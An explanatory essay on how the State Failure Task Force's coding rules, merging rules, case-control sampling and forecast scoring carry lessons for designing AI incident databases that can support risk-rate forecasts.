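# What state-instability forecasting programs teach about building predictive AI incident databases

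## What an event record needs before it can support forecasts

A record of past failures can teach lessons, but it must meet stricter conditions to support forecasts. Pilots can learn from an air-accident report even if nobody counted that year's safe flights, but estimating the chance of a crash on the next flight requires counting safe flights as well as crashes. The AI Incident Database, a public archive of harms involving AI, takes aviation as its model and cites an 81-fold fall in fatalities since 1970 "when normalized for passenger miles". Without the mileage, a low death count could mean either that an airline is safe or that it rarely flies.

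Governments have paid for forecasts of political instability since 1994, when the CIA set up the State Failure Task Force. Its members, mostly outside researchers, searched historical data for the conditions that precede the breakdown of governments. The Task Force and later programs collected data on both stable countries and those that failed. They have forecast civil wars, coups, mass killings and protests, and enough years have passed to check many of the forecasts against what happened.

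Public databases of AI incidents are much younger. According to the AI Incident Database's *Database Roadmap*, its first data set dates from 2019 and merged three existing lists. One motive was to show product and engineering teams past incidents so that they would prevent a repeat. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, builds another large collection from news reports. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* acknowledges that the collection probably captures only a subset of what happens. Neither collection includes a count of the AI systems that caused no trouble. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, tell researchers that the archive is not "a comprehensive denominator for risk rates".

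### What counts as an event, and out of how many

In a forecasting data set, an event is anything that satisfies a written rule. The full set of rules is the coding scheme, and the dated record it produces is the event list. For instance, *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, 2010) counts fighting as a civil war only if it involves state forces and kills at least 1,000 people in total and at least 100 a year. A riot that kills thirty people is not an event under that rule.

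Most instability programs forecast onsets, which are the starts of new events in places that were free of them before. Goldstone and colleagues date a war's onset to the first year with at least 100 deaths and treat the war as over after three consecutive years with fewer than 100 deaths each. A war that lasts from 1990 to 1998 therefore has only one onset, in 1990.

The unit of observation is what researchers observe over a fixed period. For Goldstone and colleagues it is one country in one year, so Kenya in 1985 is one unit and Kenya in 1986 is another. The population at risk is all the units in which an onset, the start of an event, could have occurred. It excludes countries already at war, since their wars have already begun. The base rate is the share of units at risk in which an onset did occur. Between 1955 and 2003, they found 141 onsets of instability (civil wars, but also collapses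 of democracy and some other crises) in about 7,500 country-years, a base rate of 1.9%, so a list of crises would omit the 98% of country-years without an onset.

The vocabulary for AI is less settled. The OECD paper *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. A driverless car hitting a cyclist is an AI incident. An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident. If researchers find that small changes to a street sign can fool a car's vision software, but this hasn't yet caused a crash, they have found a hazard. The AI Incident Database uses almost the same example to explain what it excludes from its incident list.

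A near miss is an event that would have caused harm if not for chance or a late safeguard. Atherton and McGregor give the example of a robot that behaves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power. They usually would not count a robot that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, because its built-in protection worked.

The near miss between the robot and the worker is an incident under the AI Incident Database's rules, which include near harm, but a hazard under the OECD's, which classify near misses as hazards. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) noted that no consensus definition had emerged by July of that year. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, still list as unresolved whether a recurring failure should count once or many times. An engineer can learn the same lesson from the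 near miss under either label, but the label affects the base rate because it determines which events are counted in the numerator.

The number of cases each record covers also matters. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. They found two matching records for 2024, which covered two cases. For 2025 they found twelve, which by their estimate covered between 10,014 and 110,025 cases, because a few records described whole groups of users rather than individuals. Records rose sixfold and estimated cases at least five-thousandfold, but neither ratio measures how much more dangerous chatbots became.

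Mengesha and colleagues recommend that analysts begin with the question "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?" The letters stand for the subject, the opportunity for harm, the risk event and the timeframe. For chatbots, the subjects are conversations between US users and conversational AI, and the opportunity arises when the user seeks support about suicide or self-harm. Filling in all four blanks defines a unit, a population at risk, an event and a period. The analyst then needs the numbers, but for most AI harms nobody publishes how many conversations, decisions or users are involved.

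Self-driving cars are an exception. California requires companies that test them to report each collision within ten days and total miles driven every year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the monthly collision reports with the self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database, which come mainly from the press. The correlation was 0.123, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one. Some of the mismatch may arise because the database also includes incidents from outside California. Even with that wider scope, the database never had more than four self-driving incidents in a month, while the state received as many as 22 collision reports. The database's reporting rate, meaning the share of real events that reach it, was evidently low and unsteady for these incidents.

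In the period for which Abraham and colleagues had mileage data, raw incident counts were flat while incidents per million miles declined slightly. The decline was small enough to be chance (p = 0.274), so it is weak evidence that the cars became safer. But it shows how incident counts can stay flat while the rate per mile falls when the fleet is growing.

### Scoring a forecast of something rare

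Suppose a forecaster flags 60 of 1,000 AI deployments as dangerous at the start of a year. A regulator watches all 1,000 for the year, and a serious incident begins in 20 of them. These numbers are invented, but the 2% base rate is close to the rate for political instability.

| | Incident followed | No incident followed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 15 | 45 | 60 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 935 | 940 |
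| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of actual events that the forecaster flagged, here 15 of 20, or 75%. Precision is the share of flagged deployments in which an event followed, here 15 of 60, or 25%. The other 45 flagged deployments are false alarms. Even so, 25% is far better than the 2% an inspector would achieve by picking deployments at random.

Accuracy, the share of all predictions that turn out right, is a poor measure here. The forecaster correctly predicted 15 incidents and 935 deployments without incidents, for an accuracy of 95%. Predicting "no event" for all 1,000 deployments would be right 980 times, for an accuracy of 98%, but that forecast would be useless because it would never identify a deployment to inspect.

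In 1884, J. P. Finley reported that more than 95% of an experimental series of tornado forecasts had proved correct, and critics responded within six months, as Murphy recounts in *The Finley Affair* (1996). Nearly all the correct forecasts were that no tornado would occur. *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a page from the Australian weather research centre CAWCR, compares the same forecasts with random chance and puts the improvement at 36%, which means Finley had some skill, but far less than the 95% figure suggested.

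Most models give each unit a score, and somebody chooses how high a score must be to raise a flag like those in the table. The AUC (area under the curve) measures how well the scores rank the units, so it doesn't depend on that threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen event has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-event, with ties counted as half. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and random scores average 0.5. If the invented forecaster gave only two scores, flagged and not flagged, its AUC would be 0.85. The "no event" forecaster gives every unit the same score, so every comparison is a tie and its AUC is 0.5.

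Researchers disagree about how far to trust AUC when events are rare. *What can we Learn from Predictive Modeling?* (2016), which deals with forecasts of international conflict, argues that the ROC curve, from which AUC is calculated, is generally inappropriate for rare events and prefers a precision-recall curve. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) argues that there are no grounds to call AUC misleading, though it grants that AUC "does not tell the full story".

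If the false alarms in the table double from 45 to 90 and nothing else changes, AUC falls from 0.85 to 0.83, while precision falls from 25% to 14%. The small change in AUC is correct, because 90 is still a small share of 980 quiet deployments. But the drop in precision matters more to an agency with enough staff to visit 60 sites. AUC measures what it is supposed to, but anyone who has to act on the flags also needs precision and recall.

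None of these scores measures calibration, which is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If the forecaster gave each flagged deployment a 25% chance of an incident and each of the others 0.5%, the forecasts were well calibrated, since incidents followed in 25% of the flagged deployments and 0.53% of the others. A forecaster who had given the same 60 flagged deployments an 80% chance would have the same recall, precision and AUC, but would have badly misled anyone deciding how much to spend on prevention.

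The Brier score catches that error. *Tipping the Balance* (2026), a study of clinical risk models, defines it as the mean squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes, where an event counts as 1 and a non-event as 0. Lower is better:

- The well-calibrated forecaster scores 0.016.
- A forecaster who gives every deployment the base rate of 2% scores 0.0196.
- The "no event" rival, who in effect says 0% throughout, scores 0.020.
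- The overconfident forecaster scores 0.034, worse than the rival who flagged nothing.

When events are rare, even a forecast that always gives the base rate gets a Brier score close to zero, so a low Brier score means little until it is compared with that baseline.

The data used to score a model also matter. With only 20 events, a modeller who tries hundreds of variables will find some that match the events by chance. An out-of-sample test guards against this by scoring the model on data not used to build or choose it. *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025), for example, reports results only from data that were not used to train the model or tune its settings. A live forecast, recorded before anyone knows the outcome, is a stricter test. Researchers who work with old data already know which wars broke out, and that knowledge can influence their choices even when the test data are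 held back.

When events are rare, even a fair test gives an imprecise result. Catching 15 of 20 onsets is statistically consistent with a true recall anywhere from about 51% to 91%. A program that forecasts two or three onsets a year therefore needs many years of results before anyone can use them to tell a good model from a mediocre one.

### Three tasks that go by the name of prediction

People use "predict" for at least three different tasks, and a program that does one well may not help with the others.

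One job is to forecast totals, such as how many people will die in battle next year or how many AI incidents a regulator should expect. Totals can be fairly easy to forecast when the process is steady. In the invented example, somebody who knew only that 20 incidents had occurred this year could forecast 20 for next year. If incidents occur independently and nothing else changes, that forecast would typically miss by four or five. That might be good enough to set a budget, but it would not identify any dangerous deployments.

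Another task is to rank units, such as countries or deployments, by how likely they are to see an onset. Recall, precision and AUC measure how well a model does this. A model built to forecast totals can fail at it. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) presents a model that extrapolates from recent fighting and finds that most future deaths fall in zones that were already active. The same model cannot forecast conflict in a zone with no recent fighting. The paper explains that models tuned to reduce overall error rarely predict an onset because the likely penalty for a false alarm outweighs the reward for a rare hit.

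*The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (2024) describes a forecasting contest run by the Violence Early Warning System project. The organisers were concerned that single-number forecasts are least informative in places with little past violence, where warning would be most useful. For example, a province with a 95% chance of no deaths and a 5% chance of 1,000 has an expected toll of 50, even though the actual toll would be either zero or 1,000. The organisers therefore asked contestants for a range of possible outcomes with their probabilities.

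Failures of a kind that has never happened before are the hardest to warn of, because the event list holds no examples and the observed base rate is zero. By contrast, a model can learn about the risk of a first civil war in a peaceful country from the many civil wars elsewhere in the list. Sidhu and colleagues list the detection of novel failure modes as an open problem for AI incident forecasting. They add that no near-miss surveillance system for AI is in wide use, so one plausible source of early signs also provides little data.

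Deepfakes, which are synthetic video, images or audio that impersonate real people, show how difficult forecasting can be. The deepfake incidents that Abraham and colleagues drew from the AI Incident Database begin in March 2017, stay near zero through 2022 and surge in 2023. After adjusting for media attention and the availability of deepfake tools, the team places the turning point earlier, in March 2022. But they had the whole series to work from. A forecaster in early 2022 had only five years of very low counts, and the obvious forecast was another year with few incidents.

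## The State Failure Task Force's list of political crises

The State Failure Task Force also started with too few events for statistical work. The plainest kind of state failure is the total collapse of central government, as in Somalia in 1991. In its Phase III report of 2000, the Task Force counted fewer than 20 such collapses since 1955. It therefore widened "state failure" to include revolutionary wars, ethnic wars, adverse regime changes, and genocides and politicides. In 1994, researchers at the University of Maryland, led by the political scientist Ted Robert Gurr, prepared the first version of the event list, which the Task Force called the "problem set".

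The wider definition produced enough cases to model, but it also meant that a forecast of "state failure" usually referred to a crisis short of collapse.

### Four kinds of event

*State Failure Problem Set* (Marshall, Gurr and Harff, 2019) contains the most recent public version of the coding scheme and covers countries from 1955 to 2018.

| Event | What qualifies | Episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Revolutionary war | A government fights an organised group that wants to overthrow it, replace its leaders or seize power in a region | 75 |
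| Ethnic war | A government fights a national, ethnic or religious minority that wants a major change in its status | 92 |
| Adverse regime change | A country shifts abruptly toward authoritarian rule, undergoes a revolution, breaks up against its rulers' will or loses central authority | 136 |
| Genocide or politicide | Authorities pursue a sustained policy that kills much of a communal group (genocide) or a political one (politicide) | 45 |

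Both kinds of war must meet the death thresholds for civil war (1,000 overall and 100 in a year), and each side must mobilise at least 1,000 people, who can be demonstrators as well as soldiers. Deaths from riots and government repression count, so the Iranian revolution of 1979 qualifies even though it consisted largely of mass demonstrations. Most of the movements that brought down communist governments in Eastern Europe in 1989 and 1990 do not qualify, because neither side used much violence, but Romania's does.

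These rules are easier to apply to history than to the present. Coders generally date a war from the first year with more than 100 deaths, but the conflict does not qualify until total deaths reach 1,000. A conflict that kills 150 people a year would reach that total in its seventh year, and coders would then have to enter an onset dated six years earlier. They must also wait to record a war's end, because they date it to the first of three quiet years. If fighting resumes after those three years, they enter a new war.

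The main test for an adverse regime change uses the Polity index, which scores each country every year from −10 (full autocracy) to +10 (full democracy). A fall of six or more points within three years counts as an adverse change. Marshall and colleagues concede that any such threshold is "somewhat arbitrary", but say that a six-point change corresponds to a real difference in how openly a country chooses its leaders or how freely political rivals compete. Even abrupt moves toward democracy do not count.

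About a third of adverse regime changes involve a collapse of authority, which Polity scores do not always show. For these cases, coders ask whether the government can still provide essential services and security to at least half the country, measured by population and territory.

Genocides and politicides have no minimum death toll, since a few hundred deaths can destroy a small group. Coders must establish that the authorities were complicit and that the victims were unarmed civilians. The killing must also last at least six months. Yet the Political Instability Task Force's (the Task Force's later name) *Consolidated Problem Set, Historical State Armed Conflicts and Regime Crises, 1955-2018* lists the Rwandan genocide as running from April to July 1994, which is too short under the written rule. The genocide obviously belongs on the list, but the coding scheme has no exception for it.

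Coders also give each year of a war three magnitude scores from 0 to 4, for the number of rebels, the number of deaths and the share of the country affected. They then average the scores and replace any fraction with 0.5. A year with 6,000 rebels (a score of 3), 1,500 deaths (2) and fighting across a fifth of the country (2) averages 2.33, which they record as 2.5.

Regime changes have different scales, which measure the loss of state authority, the damage to democratic institutions and the violence involved. A 2.5 for a war therefore does not indicate the same severity as a 2.5 for a coup. Genocides have a single scale, based on annual deaths, because Harff and colleagues could not code the alternatives reliably from their data.

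When coders have no information for a war or regime-change scale, they enter 9, meaning "no basis for judging". This keeps an unknown death toll separate from a low one, which would score 0. But for the war scales, if coders can make an informed guess from context, they enter it as an ordinary score, and the data set has no field to mark it as a guess.

### Turkey and the merging rule

In its main models, the Task Force merged events in the same country into a single case if they overlapped or if five years or less separated the end of one from the start of the next. Goldstone and colleagues justify this by arguing that crises in close succession depend on one another. If a coup sets off a war and the war leads to a massacre, counting three onsets would treat one breakdown as three independent pieces of evidence.

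Turkey has five events on the 2018 list:

- In April 1971 the military forced out a civilian government.
- In September 1980 it staged a coup.
- From August 1984 to February 2000 the state fought the Kurdish militants of the PKK.
- In June 2004 Kurdish militants renewed their attacks, and the list treats that war as still under way at the end of 2018.
- From August 2014 to July 2016 President Erdoğan concentrated power, which coders recorded as an adverse regime change.

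More than nine years separate the first two events, so 1971 stands alone. The gap between the 1980 coup and the war of 1984 is three years and eleven months, so those merge. The gap between 2000 and 2004 is four years and four months, so the second Kurdish war joins them. The regime change of 2014 overlaps that war and joins too. Five events become two cases, and the number would change with the permitted gap:

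| Longest gap that still merges | Cases | How Turkey's history divides |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 4 | 1971; 1980; 1984–2000; 2004 onward |
| 4 years | 3 | 1971; 1980–2000; 2004 onward |
| 5 years (the Task Force's rule) | 2 | 1971; 1980 onward |
| 10 years | 1 | 1971 onward |

These rows describe the same events in Turkey, but under the five-year rule the war of 2004 is not an onset, and Goldstone and colleagues do not include it among the 21 onsets they list for 1995 to 2004. The rule also changes the population at risk. Their list of episodes through 2003 shows Turkey's second case as closed in February 2000, while the 2018 list shows it as open since 1980. An analyst in 2002 could not have known which description was right, because that depended on what happened by 2005.

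Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl point out that lists of civil wars make different assumptions about whether a war belongs to particular opponents or to the whole country, and about what separates a continuing war from a new one. Turkey illustrates the second issue and India the first. India's current case in the Task Force's list began with a Sikh rebellion in Punjab in 1983 and now also includes a separatist war in Kashmir and a Maoist insurgency in the eastern forests. The rebels, their aims and their regions differ, but the conflicts overlap or follow one another closely, so the list records no new onset in India since 1983.

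The oddest entry on the 2018 list is Indonesia's, which joins eleven events into one case that runs from December 1949 to August 2005. It includes the massacres of suspected communists in 1965, the invasion of East Timor in 1975 and the unrest around Suharto's fall in 1998. Goldstone and colleagues dropped the case from their model because it began before 1955, so the model could not learn from the onset of any of those later disasters.

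Merging cuts the total count by about half. In the Phase III report, 251 events became about 135 cases. By 2018 the four files held 348 episodes, which formed 171 cases. The rule is defensible for warning that a stable country is about to become unstable, but it is much less useful for predicting whether a country already in trouble is about to get worse.

### A separate model for genocide

The Task Force built a separate model for mass killing, the clearest example of a country already in crisis getting worse. In the Phase III data, 35 of the 36 genocides and politicides began during an existing crisis. Comparing those 36 cases with peaceful countries would mostly have identified the differences between crisis and peace, which the Task Force's main model was designed to find.

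The Task Force instead asked which crises lead to mass killing. This is a conditional model: it estimates the chance of genocide given that a country is already in crisis. To get the overall risk for a country at peace, an analyst multiplies two probabilities. If a country had a 5% chance of entering a crisis, and a crisis there had a 20% chance of leading to genocide, the overall risk would be 1%. (These numbers are invented.)

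The comparison group also had to change. The Task Force compared 33 cases of genocide or politicide with 97 controls from countries that were in crisis but had not gone on to mass killing. The model classified about 79% of them correctly, only slightly better than the 75% accuracy of predicting "no genocide" for all 130. But that blanket prediction would have missed every genocide. If the model's error rate was the same in both groups, it identified about 26 of the 33, with about 20 false alarms.

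A conditional model needs a reliable way to tell which countries are in crisis, and the dates on the list make this harder than one would expect from the figure of 35 out of 36. Goldstone and colleagues listed one isolated politicide, in Syria from 1981 to 1982. The 2018 list adds a revolutionary war that began there in June 1979, almost two years before the politicide, so the politicide is no longer isolated.

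The 2018 list shows no active event in Indonesia between October 1961 and the start of the massacres in October 1965. The massacres fall inside an existing case only because that gap was shorter than five years. A forecaster who had counted only active wars and regime crises would have left Indonesia out of the model. The list also dates the killings of China's Cultural Revolution from May 1966, three months before the fighting it groups them with.

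Most mass killings on the list begin during or soon after other violence, so it makes sense to look for them there. But they appear "inside an existing crisis" partly because of the merging rule, and anyone who borrowed the method would need to check how many cases depend on that rule.

Marshall and colleagues say that the separate genocide list is no longer updated as of 2010 because these killings rarely, if ever, occur apart from other major political violence, so the Task Force does not need them to identify instability. They add that a state's intent is often hard to establish. The case list nonetheless records new episodes of mass killing starting in 2013 in the Central African Republic, 2014 in Iraq and 2017 in Venezuela. Anyone re-estimating the genocide model would have to check whether anybody looked for such episodes as thoroughly after 2010 as before.

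### Objections to the category and to a predictor

*Fixing failed states*, an essay by Logan and Preble of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, criticizes the Task Force for widening its definition after the original criteria had failed to produce enough data. The wider definition produced almost six times as many "failed" countries. Logan and Preble argue that researchers in this field invented a category first and then looked for data to fill it, and they call the resulting category "hopelessly broad".

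The list counts crises of very different severity as one case each. The collapse of Somalia is one case, and so are the conflict in Northern Ireland (listed under the United Kingdom), Mexico's war on drug traffickers, and France's change of constitution in June 1958, which gave the president much greater power.

The Task Force defended including events short of total collapse by arguing that they also often create problems for US foreign policy. That gives the CIA a reason to care about these events, but it does not show that they belong in one model. Goldstone and colleagues offer better evidence for a single model, having found that the same few variables helped to identify both civil wars and adverse regime changes two years ahead. The predictors did not match completely, though, since state-led discrimination against minorities was associated with a higher risk of civil war but had no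 significant link to regime change.

Logan and Preble mainly want to know whether failed states threaten other countries, and their complaint is hard to answer for that purpose. For forecasting, grouping different events makes sense if they share warning signs, and some of these evidently do. Renaming the project the Political Instability Task Force was a sensible concession, because "instability" describes France in 1958 better than "failure" does.

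Vreeland (2008), in *The effect of political regime on civil war*, raised a more technical objection to one of the predictors. Earlier research had found that countries in the middle of the Polity scale (anocracies) were more prone to civil war than full democracies or full dictatorships. But parts of the Polity index include a "factional" category for political competition that is "intense, hostile, and frequently violent", and the coding definition, at its most extreme, mentions civil war itself. When Vreeland removed these parts, the relationship between anocracy and civil war disappeared.

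If Vreeland is right, the earlier finding shows little more than that political violence tends to come before civil war. His criticism was a problem for the Task Force because its strongest warning sign was a partial democracy with factionalism.

Goldstone and colleagues tested the objection that factionalism merely stands in for unrest. They added direct measures of civil violence and protest to their model, using a separate data set, the Banks Cross-Polity Survey. If the objection were right, these measures should have absorbed much of factionalism's effect, but the estimated effects of regime type did not change significantly, and neither did the model's accuracy. They concluded that factionalism captures a polarised relationship among political elites rather than violence as such.

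The test answers part of the objection by showing that unrest, as the Banks survey measures it, cannot explain the result. But it cannot show that Polity's coders did not know about violence the survey missed, or about what happened next. The Center for Systemic Peace's *Data Page* describes most of its data, which include Polity, as "living", meaning that researchers revise them every year and re-examine them when new sources appear. Somebody who rescores a country for 1990 may already know that it had a civil war in 1992, and only scores frozen before the outcome could rule this out.

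Vreeland's objection matters less to a forecaster than to a theorist, because low-level violence is a good warning sign if someone records it in time. But the model is not proof that a certain kind of political system causes war.

Adverse regime changes overlap with their predictor in another way. The Polity scale stops at −10, so a country must score at least −4 before it can fall by six points. A dictatorship at −7 can enter the list through revolution, collapse or break-up, but not through a six-point fall. Some of the apparent stability of autocracies therefore comes from the definition of adverse regime change.

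The factionalism variable has a related limit. The Center for Systemic Peace explains that coders cannot record factionalism in fully institutionalised autocracies, because repression keeps rival groups from organising openly. When its researchers re-examined periods of autocratic rule, they concluded that the divisions had existed but were latent. A low score could therefore mean that a society is united or that its government has silenced dissent.

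### Revisions, disagreements and the end of Polity's funding

The Task Force repeatedly revised the problem set. According to Marshall and colleagues, a major review that ended in January 2001 "substantially altered" which cases were on the list and how coders dated them. Area experts reviewed the list on several occasions and had cases added, deleted or modified. Earlier versions listed some conflicts as both ethnic and revolutionary wars, which risked counting them twice. Coders now classify each war by its most prevalent form, although the list still includes an ethnic war and a revolutionary war in Angola with identical dates.

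The 2018 list also differs in other ways from the one in the article by Goldstone and colleagues. It moves the start of Colombia's war from May 1984 to June 1975, adds a regime change in Peru in July 1962, and moves the start of Burma's crisis from August 1961 to March 1948. With that earlier date, the rule that excluded Indonesia would also leave Burma without an onset.

Some of these changes probably corrected mistakes, but they also change the data a model learns from. Goldstone and colleagues looked for warning signs two years before each onset, so moving the start of Colombia's war nine years earlier means studying Colombia in 1973 instead of 1982.

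New cases could also be added late. The war in Guinea began in September 2000, but it was missing from the 1955–2003 data that Goldstone and colleagues used to build their model. They found it in an update about five years after it began. Anyone who had scored the Task Force's forecasts for 2000 before that update would have counted Guinea as having stayed stable.

There is less evidence on how closely coders agreed. Marshall and colleagues consider Polity scores reliable to within two points. If two scores were each off by up to two points, a recorded fall of six could reflect a true fall of anywhere from two to ten. They therefore individually review every case within two points of the threshold, which is about 15% of the cases they examine. The recorded falls can be as small as five points, which suggests that the reviewers included some cases that narrowly missed the threshold. The coding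 guidelines for the problem set include no figure for how often two people working separately would reach the same decision.

The US government had funded Polity through the Task Force since 1994. According to the Center for Systemic Peace, this funding ended on 29 February 2020, after Michael Ward, a consultant to the Task Force, had developed an algorithm to code Polity scores automatically. The Center saw a dilemma in releasing more of its own scores, because they would serve to check the algorithm's output. It has embargoed or delayed updates until it finds new funding. The public versions of both Polity and the problem set stop at 2018.

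Hand-coding every country every year is slow and expensive, so there is an obvious case for automating it. But an algorithm that reproduces past human scores may still go wrong when politics changes, and continuing to score some countries by hand would show whether it has. These scores can determine whether a country is recorded as having a political crisis. The Center now gives the United States a Polity score of 0 and records an eight-point fall, which it classes as an adverse regime change. It would be valuable to have a second set of coders score the country independently, whether or not they agreed.

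### Severity, duplicates and versions in AI records

The Task Force did not write about AI incidents, so the lessons that follow are inferences from its experience.

The Task Force left out conflicts that killed fewer than 1,000 people, so its list alone can't be used to test a threshold of 500. An AI incident database should include small harms too, and record the number of people hurt or the money lost, so that analysts can choose their own cut-offs. Like the Task Force, it should distinguish "unknown" from "none". It should also mark which figures are estimates, which the Task Force did not do.

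An incident record should also show both when the harm began and when the incident became serious. A faulty benefits algorithm might underpay a few families in January and thousands by December. If an incident counts as "serious" at 1,000 victims, a forecaster who wants early warning still needs the January date, even though nobody could have classified the incident as serious then.

Two news stories about the same crash should produce one incident, just as one war should not appear under two labels. Repeated failures are harder to count. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in March, its developer fixes the fault, and the same fault returns in October. As in the Turkish case, it is unclear whether this is one incident or two, and no merging rule will suit every purpose. The Task Force handled this best by publishing the separate events as well as the merged cases. An AI database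 could do the same by giving each failure its own record and linking related records. Users could then merge records using a gap of three months or a year and check whether their results hold.

The Task Force also made an exception that AI databases may need often. Pakistan's crises of 1971 and 1973 were only fourteen months apart, but the Task Force kept them separate because Bangladesh's secession had changed what "Pakistan" was. Similarly, a developer can replace a chatbot's underlying model without changing the chatbot's name. If the October failure came from a new model, there is a good argument for treating it as a new onset in a new unit. To apply this rule, a database would have to record which model version was running during each incident.

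Finally, if the maintainers of a database expect people to test forecasts against it, they should keep dated copies. Each record needs the date of the incident, the date it entered the database and a log of later changes. Without the entry date, somebody testing a model on 2024 data might include incidents that nobody reported until 2026, giving the model information that no forecaster had at the time. If a language model classifies the incidents, the maintainers should keep having people code a random sample by hand. Otherwise they can't tell a change in AI failures from a change in the classifier.

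## How case-control sampling inflated the early risk estimates

The problem set gave the Task Force the dates of past crises, but its forecasters also needed to know what countries were like before a crisis and how they differed from countries that stayed stable. Collecting that information takes a lot of work. Finding 100 facts, such as infant mortality, for each of the roughly 7,500 country-years that Goldstone and colleagues studied would mean collecting 750,000 values, nearly all of them from country-years in which no crisis began.

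The Task Force used a case-control sample, a design from epidemiology that requires less data. It kept every crisis (the cases) and drew about three stable country-years at random for each one (the controls). With the 141 onsets in Goldstone and colleagues' data, that means 423 controls and 564 country-years in all, less than 8% of all country-years in the data. Epidemiologists use this design to compare each patient with a rare cancer to a few healthy people, which is much quicker than following a whole city for decades.

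Case-control sampling loses little precision, because precision depends mostly on the size of the smaller group, which is limited to the crises that have happened. For a weak predictor, three controls per case provide about 75% of the statistical information that unlimited controls would, and five provide about 83%. *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data* (King and Zeng, 2001) says that researchers will seldom want more than about two to five controls per event. Its example is a data set on pairs of countries since the Second World War, with 303,814 yearly observations, of which only 1,042 were at war. Keeping all the wars and five controls for each would require 6,252 observations in total. A companion paper, *Explaining Rare Events in International Relations* (King and Zeng, 2001), puts the possible saving at 99% of data collection costs, excluding the fixed costs of starting a project.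 Researchers could spend that money on better measures for fewer observations.

### The missing correction

A case-control sample contains a much higher proportion of crises than the real world. In the Task Force's sample, about one country-year in four preceded a crisis, compared with about one in fifty in reality. Without a correction, a model fitted to the sample gives probabilities as if a quarter of all country-years led to a crisis.

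The Task Force had published probabilities of this kind. *Improving Forecasts of State Failure* (King and Zeng 2001), the first independent scholarly evaluation of its work, found that they were much too high and that every country-year prediction was highly biased. *State Failure* (King 2005), a blog post about the critique, gives two examples. The Task Force had reported a 0.72 probability of failure for Brazil, but its own model, correctly interpreted, implied 0.11. For Somalia, it had reported 0.45, and the model implied 0.04.

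The size of the error depends on the fraction of quiet years sampled. Suppose 1,000 country-years include 19 onsets and 981 quiet years, and a researcher keeps all 19 onsets but draws only 57 of the quiet years as controls. Each control then represents 981/57, or 17.2, quiet years. Suppose also that poor democracies with bitter factional politics account for 5 of the onsets and 172 of the quiet years. Their real probability of an onset is 5/177, or 2.8%. The sample keeps all 5 onsets but only about 10 of the quiet years, so the probability appears to be 5/15, or 33%.

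The correction is easiest to make using odds, the number of events divided by the number of non-events. The sample odds are 5/10 and the real odds are 5/172, so the sample odds are 17.2 times too high. This factor is the same for every type of country because random sampling keeps the same share of quiet country-years from each.

To write this generally, let τ be the real base rate and ȳ the share of events in the sample. By Bayes' rule, the odds of an onset for a country with characteristics X are:

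real odds = [P(X | event) / P(X | no event)] × [τ / (1 − τ)]

sample odds = [P(X | event) / P(X | no event)] × [ȳ / (1 − ȳ)]

The first bracket is the same in both lines. Random sampling changes the number of quiet country-years but not, on average, the mix of countries among them. Dividing the second line by the first cancels that bracket:

sample odds / real odds = [(1 − τ) / τ] × [ȳ / (1 − ȳ)]

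So the analyst converts the model's probability to odds, divides by the right-hand side, and converts back with the formula probability = odds / (1 + odds).

With ȳ = 0.25 and τ = 0.019, the divisor is 51.6 × 0.333, or 17.2. Brazil's reported probability of 0.72 equals odds of 0.72/0.28, or 2.57. Dividing by 17.2 gives corrected odds of 0.149, and the corrected probability is 0.149/1.149, or 0.13. The same steps give 0.045 for Somalia.

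| | Brazil | Somalia |
|---|---|---|
| Probability the Task Force reported | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| The same as odds | 2.57 | 0.82 |
| Corrected with τ = 1.9% (divisor 17.2) | 0.130 | 0.045 |
| Corrected with τ = 1.63% (divisor 20.1) | 0.114 | 0.039 |
| Corrected probability King reports | 0.11 | 0.04 |

These results are slightly higher than King's because they use a 1.9% base rate from Goldstone and colleagues' later data, which cover different years and a revised list of events. The critique's figures appear to be based on a lower rate. In a footnote, King and Zeng convert the Task Force's probability threshold for flagging a country, 0.25 or 0.26, into a corrected value of 0.01634. If ȳ was 0.25, that conversion implies a base rate of about 1.6%, which reproduces both published figures.

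In a logistic regression, the usual model for yes-or-no outcomes, analysts only need to subtract the logarithm of the divisor (2.85 for a divisor of 17.2) from the model's constant term. The coefficients on the predictors need no correction. Analysts can instead weight the data before fitting the model, so that each event counts as 0.076 of an observation and each control as 1.31. King and Zeng find that weighting works better when the model has the wrong form, but they warn that the usual method of computing standard errors is badly biased with weighted data.

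The Task Force could have made the correction without collecting new data, because its data set already recorded whether each country had failed in each year.

### Which results the error affected

The correction divides every country's odds by the same number, so it doesn't change the Task Force's rankings or odds ratios. Brazil still ranks as riskier than Somalia, with odds 3.1 times as high. Recall and AUC don't change either, apart from random variation in which controls were sampled.

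Case-control sampling distorts the ratios between countries' probabilities. Brazil's reported probability was 1.6 times Somalia's, but after correction it is about 2.9 times as high. The Task Force had overstated Brazil's risk by a factor of six or seven and Somalia's by a factor of eleven, so dividing every probability by the same number would not have corrected the published table.

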